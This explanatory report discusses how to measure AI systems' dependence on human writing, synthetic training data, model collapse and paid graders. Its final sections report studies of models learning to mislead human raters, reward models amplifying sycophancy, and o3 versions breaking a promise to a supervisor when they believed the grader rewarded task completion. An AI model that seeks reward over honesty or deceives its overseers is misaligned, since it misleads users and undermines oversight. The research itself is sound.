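A model can lose a point for giving the current answer if the tester's answer key is out of date. When Hu and colleagues checked for such errors by hand, they traced 86% of the faulty entries to changes in the world or in the source pages. Entries where the key and the live-search answers disagree are therefore worth checking first.

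To measure how much a model depends on web pages, one can switch search off, or leave it on and remove the pages that contain the answer, and the two methods can give very different results. With search off, six models in the *LiveBrowseComp* study correctly answered an average of 26.1% of the questions in an older set. With search on but the useful pages removed, they averaged 6.2%, because they kept searching and abandoned answers that they would otherwise have got right. The 6.2% figure is closer to what would happen if publishers withdrew their pages and nobody adjusted the software.

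**Pages that copy one another.** Ten results may all repeat one news agency report, which causes the same problem as the two websites with the strike notice. A tester can detect this by grouping pages that share wording or errors and removing a whole group at once. Copies can also make old news look new. Hu and colleagues built a second test set in which some misleading pages repeat an outdated claim under a recent date, so a model can't succeed just by trusting the newest page.

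### Who or what produced the pages

Even a well-run test measures dependence on new pages, and not all of them are human writing. An audit of sources fills this gap. The tester saves every result the system received, and classifies each page by where its information came from:

| Kind of page | Example | What the supply depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | A reporter's account of a union meeting | People who could stop writing |
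| Machine-written | A chatbot's summary of that account | A model, and usually the original account |
| Sensor or database output | The magnitude of last night's earthquake | Instruments, and people who maintain them |
| Official record | A revised drug label | Staff who have to publish it |

The last two kinds make up much of the material in these tests. *LiveBrowseComp* takes its facts from six regularly updated sources, including earthquake records, a register of software vulnerabilities and a sports database. Of the 225 facts that Walters and colleagues used, 135 came from drug labels, company filings and official classifications of chemicals, and 90 from Wikipedia. People wrote most of the official records, but companies have to file their accounts even if people use chatbots instead of reading them. Luna's 75% is therefore much weaker evidence of dependence on journalists and volunteer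 editors than it seems.

The audit should cover the short extracts in the list of search results as well as the pages that a system cites, and note which extracts contained the answer. Luna opened no page in 53.6% of its live searches and answered from the extracts. In one case, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over as chief executive of PayPal, it wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss held the job and cited an old article on PayPal's website.

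To turn the audit into a measurement, the tester removes all pages of one kind from the frozen results and runs the questions again. If accuracy barely changes without the human-written pages, the other kinds can replace them for these questions. When removing a reporter's article, the tester should also remove any machine-written summary of it, since the summary would not exist without the article.

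### How much of the web is machine-written

Auditors can't ask every page's author whether a model wrote it, so they use detectors, programs that estimate this from the text's style. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, applied two detectors to 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl. They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited, and that this share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .gov and .edu sites, and it was also lower on sites that many other important sites link to. If a chatbot's search tool favours such sites, its sources may contain less machine-written text than the web as a whole.

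In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) put the share at only 10% of English pages in July 2026. Both studies used Common Crawl and had one detector in common, but Visokay and colleagues left out pages with under 500 characters of text, added a second detector for English and corrected for the detectors' errors, including machine-written text the detectors missed. It is unclear how much each difference contributes to the gap. Both studies were careful, yet their estimates differ threefold, which is a good reason not to rely on either figure alone.

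Both figures include old pages, so the machine-written share of new ones must be higher. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Dolezal and colleagues estimated about 35% for websites newly published by mid-2025, according to their abstract in drwebdomain.blog's *New Research* (2026). The marketing firm Graphite looked only at English articles and lists. It found that about half of the new ones were written mainly by models, and that this share had hardly changed since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). A reasonable summary is that the machine-written share of new English pages is between a third and a half, depending on the type of page and on how much machine editing counts.

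The estimates share some weaknesses. Pew Research Center reports that only 10–15% of pages carry a machine-readable date, and these are not a random sample. Pew's main detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and most of these must be false alarms. Detectors do worse on short texts, and one of the two that Visokay and colleagues used found only about 15% of the machine-written text in a test in several other languages. Judging a single page is riskier still. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The writer denies using AI, and the question remains open.

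Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not show who supplied the information. If the secretary of a village football club types in Saturday's scores and has a chatbot write the match report, the detector will classify the page as machine-written. But an AI system that looks up the result on that page still depends on the scores the secretary entered.

### Whether the supply is drying up

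A growing share of machine-written pages doesn't mean that people are writing less, because machines may be adding pages. Finding out whether people are writing less requires counts of human contributions. The most dramatic count comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* reports that users asked 1,442 questions in July 2026, down from about 207,000 in March 2014.

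The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* points out that the site's decline began around 2014, more than eight years before ChatGPT, though many people blame AI. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports that questions fell 78% in the year to December 2025, to 3,862, and attributes this to programmers' switch to AI assistants. That is plausible for the latest collapse, but the site must already have been below a tenth of its peak a year earlier. An archive with millions of answers also leaves less to ask. Poleg notes in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that the count covers only one platform, not all programming.

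The lost questions may also have been the least useful ones. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study by Sharma and Li of 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. After ChatGPT's launch, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. This finding is less reassuring now, because the entire site receives fewer questions in a month than that increase.

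Other sources can sometimes replace the forum. Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Still Fresh?*, took 203 Stack Overflow questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, and used a language model to check whether ten collections of code and documentation contained the facts needed to answer them. In October 2025 the collections still covered all but one question. LangChain's own collection had shrunk by two thirds in a year, but other projects' documents had filled the gap. However, programmers had already asked these questions by 2024. A fault that a new tool's makers haven't noticed is a harder case, because the documentation won't mention it and users may now discuss it only with their AI assistants.

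The Wikimedia Foundation reports an 8% fall in human page views on Wikipedia. *The Paradox of Reuse in 2026* (Vincent and Pham, 2026) cites this figure and notes that it followed an improvement in the foundation's bot detection. Page views measure reading, not editing, and a small minority does most of the editing on such sites. The number of editors could stay steady for years while readers leave, or fall for reasons unrelated to AI. The worry is that fewer new editors will join, since people who never visit Wikipedia are unlikely to start editing it or donate to it.

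This is the older form of what Vincent and Pham call the paradox of reuse. A search engine or chatbot that answers from a site's content without sending readers there weakens the site, and eventually itself. Critics can reply that the sites have been weakening for years while AI has kept improving. Vincent and Pham accept this, and explain it by separating how much effort people put into producing knowledge from where the results end up. A programmer who fixes a bug with an AI agent still produces a solution, perhaps a better one than before, but the record now goes to the AI company's servers instead of a public forum. The public benefits as long as the company trains on such records and sells access cheaply, and the company could stop doing either. Vincent and Pham also acknowledge that the harm may not have had time to appear.

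Their essay doesn't test its explanation. If the explanation is right, some human input has moved from new writing to steering and user corrections, so a fall in public posts overstates the fall in total human input. A search tool still can't use the private records of this input to answer questions today. The records may help the next model if the developer trains on them, but other developers can't obtain them.

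Repeating the search test every year with new questions would show whether public writing is becoming scarce, but the withdrawal effect alone could be misleading. Suppose a model scores 20% on recent programming questions without search and 90% with it, for a withdrawal effect of 78%. If people stop posting solutions and the score with search drops to 50%, the effect falls to 60%. The system would appear less dependent on human writing because there was less of it to find.

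## Testing whether the next model needs new human writing

A search test measures what a finished model loses when recent pages disappear, but not whether its developer needs recent human writing to train the next one. The developer might need it for two reasons. Human text is varied, and a model trained on narrower material may handle unusual subjects and styles badly. Human text also records events, and a model can't learn who won last month's election unless somebody writes it down. A developer could need new text for one of these reasons but not the other.

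### How to run the test

The basic method is to train several models that differ only in how much new human text they get.

1. Give all models of one generation the same size and the same amount of training text.
2. Let new human text make up, for example, 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the text added since the last generation, and fill the gap with synthetic data. Check the "human" text first, since a third or more of new English pages are machine-written.
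3. Run one series in which the added text replaces the old text, and another in which the old text stays.
4. Have each model write the synthetic text for its successor, and continue for several generations, because small losses can build up.
5. Score every model on human text it has not seen, with separate results for rare subjects, and on questions about recent events with search switched off.

Full-sized models are too expensive for these tests, so researchers use small ones. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), for example, a model with 400 million weights needs 8 billion tokens (words or word fragments), but human text supplies only 5, 10 or 15% of them. The researchers compare ways of extending this text and score each against a model trained on text without repetition.

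### How model collapse happens

The main danger is model collapse, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. When models learn from text that earlier models wrote, errors build up over the generations. Rare material disappears first. The output of later models may bear little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

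The simplest case uses numbers instead of text. Suppose people's heights follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ², which measures how widely the heights spread. The first "model" is a normal distribution fitted to n of these heights. The tester draws n new heights from the first model, fits the second model to those alone, and repeats the process.

Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The mean is then the sample average x̄, and the variance is:

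s² = (1/n) × Σ (xⱼ − x̄)²

On average this is slightly smaller than σ², because x̄ comes from the same sample and lies closer to it than μ does. An identity gives the exact difference:

Σ (xⱼ − x̄)² = Σ (xⱼ − μ)² − n(x̄ − μ)²

The first sum on the right averages nσ². The average of n heights has variance σ²/n, so the last term averages σ². That leaves (n − 1)σ², and dividing by n gives (n − 1)/n × σ². Every generation shrinks the expected variance by the same factor, so after t generations:

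expected variance = ((n − 1) / n)ᵗ × σ²

With samples of 100, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations. With samples of 10,000, 99% is left.

A typical run with samples of 100 ends with only about 13% of the original variance, which is below the average because a few runs that stay wide pull the average up. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance at σ². But the typical run still shrinks, to about 36%, because random errors multiply. For example, a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99%. Shumailov and colleagues use the corrected estimate in their theorem and prove that the variance still eventually goes to zero.

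Text can lose rare subjects in a similar way. If one page in 10,000 mentions a certain village festival, a sample of 5,000 pages has a 61% chance of missing it. Once the festival is missing from one generation's training text, later generations can't recover it from that text.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model by repeatedly training it further on the previous version's output. The model became worse at predicting the original articles when they kept none of the original text, but only slightly worse when they mixed a random 10% of it into each generation's training data.

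### Keeping the old text

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked what happens when developers keep all the original data and add each generation's synthetic data to it. They worked out the answer for linear models, which fit a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Data for each new model | Error at generation t | t = 10 | t = 100 |
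|---|---|---|---|
| Only the newest synthetic batch | t | 10 | 100 |
| Only synthetic data, but a growing amount | about 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| The original data and every synthetic batch | 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/t² | 1.55 | 1.63 |

When the data accumulate, the batch added at generation i makes up 1/i of the total, so its random noise shifts the fitted model only 1/i as far. Because the error is a squared distance, the batch adds 1/i² as much error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. In the middle row, the amount of data grows just as fast, but the original data are gone and the error keeps rising. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the bound beyond linear models.

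Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in language models with up to 125 million weights. The error rose over the generations when they replaced the old text with synthetic text, and stayed level or fell when they kept both. However, their "original" text was TinyStories, a set of children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. The experiment therefore shows that keeping the original data helps, but not that the original data must be human-written.

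Developers can easily meet this condition because they have no reason to delete the text they have collected. A developer with a good archive could avoid runaway collapse even if people stopped writing.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a similar argument about the research as a whole. They found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off, which one group of researchers called collapse and another called avoiding collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most alarming predictions assume developers throw away all earlier data, and that the loss of rare material is the more realistic danger.

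A bounded error can still be serious. In the linear model of *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), even a small fixed share of low-quality synthetic data leaves an error that no amount of extra data removes. This doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who asked whether the error grows over generations, not whether more data would reduce it. Researchers still disagree about how much human data is enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), another theoretical paper, puts the amount higher than earlier work implied.

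Average scores can also hide damage. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained a model on instructions it had generated. Its strong skills could improve while its weak ones got worse. Work since 2024 suggests that runaway collapse is avoidable, but has not ruled out a gradual loss of rare knowledge and weak skills.

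### How much training text is synthetic

Developers use synthetic text partly because they expect to run short of human text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and for how many times developers can usefully train a model on the same text. They expected developers to be using all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a training set of more than 32 trillion tokens, about a tenth of that stock. Many leading developers don't publish such figures, so some may be closer to the limit.

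The share of synthetic text has grown quickly in some models. The developers of the open K2 models prioritized natural text in *K2-V2* (2025), although they included about 950 billion words of generated questions and answers. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a mix of 20 trillion tokens, for which a data company generated over 8 trillion. If all of these went into the mix, it was about 40% synthetic.

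Other reports don't allow such a calculation. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, combines filtered and synthetic web text into one category, which made up 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion. DeepSeek removes mass-produced, automatically generated text from the web pages it collects to lower the risk of model collapse. It could still use synthetic data, since a developer can control the quality and variety of text it generates itself.

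People can supply much of the content in training data that is mostly synthetic. Yandex, the Russian search company, separates semi-synthetic from fully synthetic text in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). Semi-synthetic text includes rewritten web pages. For instance, a statement that Peter I founded Saint Petersburg in 1703 becomes a guide's speech to tourists on a riverboat. The wording is new, but the fact comes from the original page. Fully synthetic text consists of tasks and solutions that a model created from scratch.

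Most of the synthetic text in Sirovatka and colleagues' mix, about 6.5 trillion tokens, is rewritten web text. By contrast, nearly 17% of the *K2-Horizon* training text is worked solutions to problems. Its developers leave most synthetic text unchecked, because a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid working and only a few wrong ones. Variety was the main constraint when they designed the data, since generated text easily falls into a few repetitive patterns.

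Rewriting helps because a model learns a fact better when its training data states the fact in several forms. Yandex trained models on encyclopedia pages that contained the answers to a test. Repeating the pages gave a score of 59.5%, and adding rewrites and questions raised it by 6.9 percentage points. Yandex also checked whether its training set contained the web pages most useful for answering such questions. It had never collected 41% of those pages, and its filters had removed another 24%. For these facts, better collection of existing pages would have helped more than new writing.

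Rewriting requires human text, but the text can be old. NVIDIA produced 2.1 trillion new tokens for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) by rewriting pages that Common Crawl had copied between 2013 and 2025.

### Replacing human text step by step

In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) replaced human examples with synthetic ones while keeping the total number fixed. They used eight datasets for training models to check claims or answer questions about a given text. On almost all of them, replacing up to 90% of the examples did little harm, but replacing the last 10% lowered performance considerably. Putting 125 human examples back into a set of 5,000 reliably improved performance.

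Ashok and May also estimated how many extra synthetic examples would match the gain from 200 human ones. The median was 237 for one claim-checking dataset, 16,905 for another, and 36,901 for questions about fairy tales. A human example was worth about one synthetic example in the first case and about 185 in the last. Ashok and May warn against taking the largest figures literally, because they come from extending a fitted curve far beyond the data.

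The experiment tested further training for a narrow task, not pretraining. Many of the human examples also came from annotators, so the result applies as much to paid training work as to new writing. Even the fully synthetic sets depended on people, because the model generated them from existing texts, with human examples in its prompt.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) pretrained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights, varying the synthetic share of the training data from 0 to 100%. For text rewritten in a clear, encyclopedic style, the best share was consistently about 30%. When a third of the data was rewritten text and the dataset was larger, models reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than with web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no better than training on web text, and textbooks written by a model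 from outlines were notably worse.

| Share of human text | With rewritten pages | With model-written textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | Better than web text alone | Better than web text alone once there is enough data |
| 33% | Similar to the 67% mix | Worse than web text alone |
| None | No better than web text alone | Notably worse than web text alone |

The human text in this experiment was unfiltered, so part of the gain from rewriting probably comes from cleaning up bad pages. Kang and colleagues also trained only one generation on synthetic text, so the results don't show whether losses would build up over further generations. Their largest models were small by current standards, and a high share of synthetic text seemed to hurt larger models more.

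*It's All Training* (2026) describes a model trained entirely on synthetic text. The researchers generated almost 80 billion tokens from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a few smaller sources, and used them to train a model with about 600 million weights. They compared it with two otherwise identical models trained on human text, one on English Wikipedia and the other on educational documents. Even after extra training in how to answer questions, the two human-text models scored 16 to 17 points lower than the synthetic-text model on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points lower on open-ended ones.

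This seems to contradict Kang and colleagues, but the synthetic text was different, consisting largely of questions, answers and written-out reasoning. The generators that produced it had learned from examples supplied by a leading AI model, so the new model benefited from the human input stored in the leading model as well as from the articles. It still did much worse than a comparable open model on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, presumably because 58,698 articles leave a lot out. A small model can therefore learn a lot from a modest amount of old human text if a stronger model is available to expand it. The experiment can't show how the strongest model would be trained this way.

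### New events

These experiments test human text as a source of variety, style and general skill, but none varies how recent the text is. Kang and colleagues measured error on text collections from 2016 and 2020, and Yandex chose facts that don't change. A model could do well on such tests without any text from the past year.

Rewriting existing text can't supply information about events that nobody has recorded. Even the fully synthetic training set in *It's All Training* needed 130 added documents, some of them about recent events and AI research. *Motif 3* (2026) reports collecting text through March 2026 and gives that month as the model's knowledge cutoff. NVIDIA added 173 billion tokens of code published up to September 2025 for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*. New code provides fresh examples of programming and records how current tools work.

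The record need not enter the weights, though. Yandex relies on search for rapidly changing facts, and many developers could do the same. This makes the next model less dependent on new writing in training, but more dependent on it when answering questions. Suppose a developer trains two versions of a model, with and without the past year's human text, and gets these invented scores:

| Text added to the old training set | General skills | Past year's events, search off | Past year's events, search on |
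|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten old text only | 64% | 15% | 86% |
| Rewritten old text and new human text | 65% | 60% | 89% |

Leaving new writing out of training lowers the model's score by 2% on general skills and by 75% on recent events when the model can't search. When it can search, the score on recent events falls by only 3%, because the model can still look up the pages that the developer left out. If nobody had written those pages, search would find nothing and the score would fall by 83%, to about 15%. The tester should therefore remove new writing from the training set and the search index separately, and then from both at once.

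## Measuring dependence on paid trainers and graders

Paid trainers and graders finish their work on a model before it is released, so a tester cannot measure the model's dependence on them by stopping their work after release. Instead, the tester has to train several models with different amounts of that work and compare them.

### From a comparison to a training signal

A nurse reads two answers to a question about a two-month-old baby's fever. Answer A tells the parents to call a doctor at once, and answer B tells them to wait until morning. She marks A as the safer one. Her mark covers only these two answers, but the developer needs a score for any answer the model might write. It therefore uses many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which reads a question and an answer and produces a score, r. The standard assumption is that the chance of a person preferring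 one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here σ is a function that turns any difference in scores into a probability, not the elasticity or the spread it stood for earlier. Equal scores give 50%. If the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted chance that the nurse picks A is 82%.

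*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which training minimizes the average of −ln P over the choices people made. If the nurse picks A, this penalty is 0.20, and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If she picks B, the penalty is 1.70, and training pushes the scores towards each other about 4.5 times as hard. The choices that the reward model rated least likely therefore change it most, whether they come from expertise or a misclick. Adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself.

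The developer then has the language model answer many new questions, scores the answers with the reward model, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model from changing too much from its earlier version. OpenAI used this method in 2022 for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. A newer method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the human choices without a separate reward model.

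*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a simpler way to use the scores, by drawing N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. It also shows why small faults in the scores matter. Suppose 1% of a model's answers affirm a user's mistaken belief, and the reward model wrongly gives those answers the top score. The share of users who get such an answer rises from 1% with N = 1 to about 10% with N = 10 and 63% with N = 100.

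### What can replace the graders

Developers now have several ways to get a training signal without asking a person about each answer.

| Technique | What it replaces | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | A person's choice between two answers | Principles or instructions for the judging model, and checks on its choices |
| Written rubrics | A person's overall verdict on an answer | The criteria, or reference answers from which a model can derive them |
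| Verifiable rewards | Any human look at the answer | Tasks, and tests or known answers |
| Simulated work environments | A person who watches an agent do a job | Realistic tasks, copies of the software, and a definition of success |

AI feedback goes back to Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model judges answers against written principles. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says one human comparison costs about $1 or more, and one AI comparison less than a cent. It describes AI preference data as "low-noise and high-bias". A judging model that favours long answers will do so every time, whereas the mistakes of several tired people partly cancel out.

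A rubric is a checklist for one question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn it into a score like this:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

A judging model sets cⱼ to 1 if the answer meets criterion j and to 0 if it doesn't. The criterion's weight, wⱼ, is 1.0 if it is essential, 0.7 if it is important and 0.3 if it is optional. For the baby's fever, an essential criterion might be to advise calling a doctor at once, an important one to list danger signs, and an optional one to explain how to take a temperature. An answer that meets only the essential and optional criteria gets 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check, such as whether the final number is right.

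Simulated work environments are copies of ordinary software in which agents can practise. The startup Deeptune spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026). An agent can try the same invoice-approval task thousands of times in such a copy, but somebody has to decide which invoices it should have rejected.

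Some researchers have stopped using human labels. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trains a reward model for images without paid graders, by treating a caption from the web as better than an altered version of the same caption. But people presumably wrote many of the captions, so part of the dependence has moved from paid training work to writing that the developer can collect for free.

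### How to run the test

1. Decide which human task to remove. Comparing answers, writing rubrics and writing reference answers are separate jobs, and a model may be able to do one but not another.
2. Start every run from the same base model. Replace 0, 50, 90 and 100% of the human labels with AI labels, then add steps such as 95 and 97.5% wherever quality starts to fall.
3. Run one series with a fixed number of labels and another with a fixed budget.
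4. Score the finished models on human judgement that played no part in training, and include the untrained base model.
5. Repeat each run with different random seeds, and look for the point where the loss exceeds the variation between seeds.

In step 3, the series with a fixed number of labels tests whether an AI label is as good as a human one, and the series with a fixed budget tests whether a developer should buy human labels at all. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human comparison costs $1.30 and a synthetic one about one cent, including the conversation it refers to. At those prices, $13,000 buys 10,000 human comparisons or about 1.3 million synthetic ones. If the developer splits the budget equally between the two, people receive half the money but supply less than 1% of the comparisons.

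*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) provides a good template for step 4. It took pairs of AI-written hypotheses that scientists had scored differently and counted how often a reward model or an AI judge preferred the one scientists had scored higher. Taking the test from a different source than the training labels also helps. Ashok and May, whose models' performance fell most when the last 10% of human examples were replaced, checked whether human examples had helped only because the models learned the quirks of the human-written test. They trained models on some datasets and tested them on another, and replacing human examples still hurt performance.

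The tester should measure more than the reward model's accuracy, because a developer could lose a good share of its careful graders and see little change in that figure. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the two answers in a growing share of human comparisons. Halving the average gap between the scores of better and worse answers took swapping 16% of the labels for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one. The usual accuracy figure was even less sensitive to the swaps. With half of the labels swapped, which leaves no information about preference, the reward model still ranked answers partly by length.

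### What the replacement experiments found

Xu and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, had GPT-4o choose between pairs of answers from two well-known datasets. They trained some models on these choices and others on human labels, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each with the model they had started from. On chat answers, the model trained on human labels won 55.7% of the comparisons and the one trained on AI labels won 49.2%. A model that gained nothing from training would win 50%, so AI labels lost the whole gain. The 12% drop in win rate understates this loss. On summaries of forum posts, the figures were 60.2% and 59.2%, so AI labels kept about nine tenths of the gain.

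Xu and colleagues then tested how few human labels would be enough if people labelled only the hard cases. A reward model trained on AI labels will disagree with some of those labels and barely agree with others, and these labels are the most likely to be wrong. The team replaced some of them with human labels, retrained the reward model and repeated the process. With human labels for 6% of the chat pairs, the final model won 58.1% of its comparisons, more than when people labelled every pair. Xu and colleagues attribute this to their method's removal of noisy labels. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs gave a win rate of 52.5%. When the reward model corrected itself without human labels, its accuracy stayed at about 75% for five rounds.

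*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a similar division of labour on a much larger scale. Fewer than 20 annotators worked for about nine months, and their labels guided the automatic selection of tens of millions of further pairs. Adding 12 million pairs without this selection barely improved the reward model. At the stated rate of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week and $0.10 to $0.70 each, the human work would have cost roughly $8,000 to $80,000. The developers credit the annotators with most of the improvement, even though the dependence on them looks negligible when measured by share of cost or labels.

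The amount of human labelling needed depends on how often the AI labeller is wrong. *ACT as Human* (2025) uses a second model to flag doubtful labels for people to check. If the AI labeller is right 85% of the time and the second model finds every mistake, people need to label 15% of the data. In practice, the second model misses some mistakes. Having people label a further 10% nearly closed the remaining gap in four of six datasets and narrowed it in the other two.

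Banerjee and colleagues found human labels less useful. They trained three base models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, on human or synthetic data at equal cost. Synthetic data did as well or better at every budget up to $1,000, and most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars. On general helpfulness, $13,000 of human data eventually beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models, but human data never did so on summaries. The summary score of one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human comparisons, and the model needed about 6,000 to recover.

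This result calls for caution because an AI judge scored the models, and it may favour the same kinds of answers as the AI that labelled the synthetic data. Banerjee and colleagues compared the judge with two of the paper's authors on 50 cases per task. It agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other, but for summaries the two authors agreed only 60% of the time. The synthetic data also differed from the human data in its conversations and answers, not just its labels. The human datasets varied a great deal too. Training on one that infers preferences from Reddit votes made every model worse, so "human data" is too broad to test as a single category.

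Banerjee and colleagues also found that mixing the two kinds of data usually gave worse results than the better kind alone. This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, but they used people to correct particular mistakes in one dataset, while Banerjee and colleagues combined two separate datasets in proportion to a budget. On this evidence, where the human labels go matters most. A test that replaces labels at random won't measure this, so it should also include a run in which people label only the doubtful cases.

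Experiments with rubrics show more clearly which human task matters. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on 3,500 medical questions and tested it against rubrics that doctors had written for other questions. The model scored 34.8% when trained with doctors' rubrics, 35.9% with model-written rubrics based on reference answers, and 32.0% with model-written rubrics produced without those answers. So a model could replace the people who wrote the rubrics, as long as it could see a good answer. The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells human training data, and they stress the value of human guidance, but their figures also show that most of it was replaceable.

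| What AI replaced | Score with human input | Score with AI only |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between chat answers (Xu and colleagues) | 55.7% | 49.2% |
| Choices between summaries (Xu and colleagues) | 60.2% | 59.2% |
| Summaries and the choices between them, for Llama-3.1-8B (Banerjee and colleagues) | 59% | 72% |
| Medical rubrics, with reference answers kept (Gunjal and colleagues) | 34.8% | 35.9% |
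| Medical rubrics, without reference answers (Gunjal and colleagues) | 34.8% | 32.0% |

*RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics written by a model overlapped little with doctors' rubrics for the same questions. The training results show, though, that a rubric can differ from the doctor's and still work. *Rubricon* (2026) presents a method for generating rubrics automatically but recommends that experts always review them. As models improve, the flaws in their answers become harder to see, so a rubric that separated good answers from bad ones last year may no longer do so.

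All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and most used labels for ordinary chat or summaries. They are good evidence that a developer can replace most routine human comparisons, but much weaker evidence that it can replace a physicist who writes new research problems, which is closer to the work developers now pay most for.

### When the model learns to please the grader

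A model can learn what its grader likes instead of what the developer wanted, even when the grader is human. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on human approval raised approval without necessarily making answers more correct, and that people accepted wrong answers more often after the training. A replacement test that measures only approval could count this as an improvement. Where a correct answer exists, the tester should also record whether the model gave it.

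In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) looked for the same problem in models trained with automated graders. A reward-seeking model is hard to recognize because it behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers therefore made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other stated the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

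The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. On coding style, where the documents described the grader's preferences as conflicting with those of users or developers, later versions also followed the grader more on average, though the trend varied between tests.

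Any claim that an automated grader has replaced a human one is hard to test. If the final test resembles the training grader, a model that has learned what graders reward will pass it, and the measured loss from removing people will be close to zero. The tester needs cases where the grader's known preference conflicts with the user's request, and people to judge whether the request was met. Those judges are also a human input, and a developer may still need them after it stops paying for comparisons.

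### What developers spend on human judgement

Outsiders can rarely run these tests on a leading model, but they can sometimes see what its developer pays for. The best-documented case is Mercor, which recruits professionals to train and grade AI models. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, the company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its revenue for those six months was 70% higher than for all of 2025, which was therefore about $360 million. Some retellings describe the 70% as growth over the first half of 2025, which greatly understates the growth.

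The research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor was taking in revenue at a rate of $3 billion a year by the end of October, up from $760 million at the end of 2025. These figures include everything customers pay. About two thirds of that goes to the workers, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's article. At that share, contractors would have received roughly $410 million in the first half of the year.

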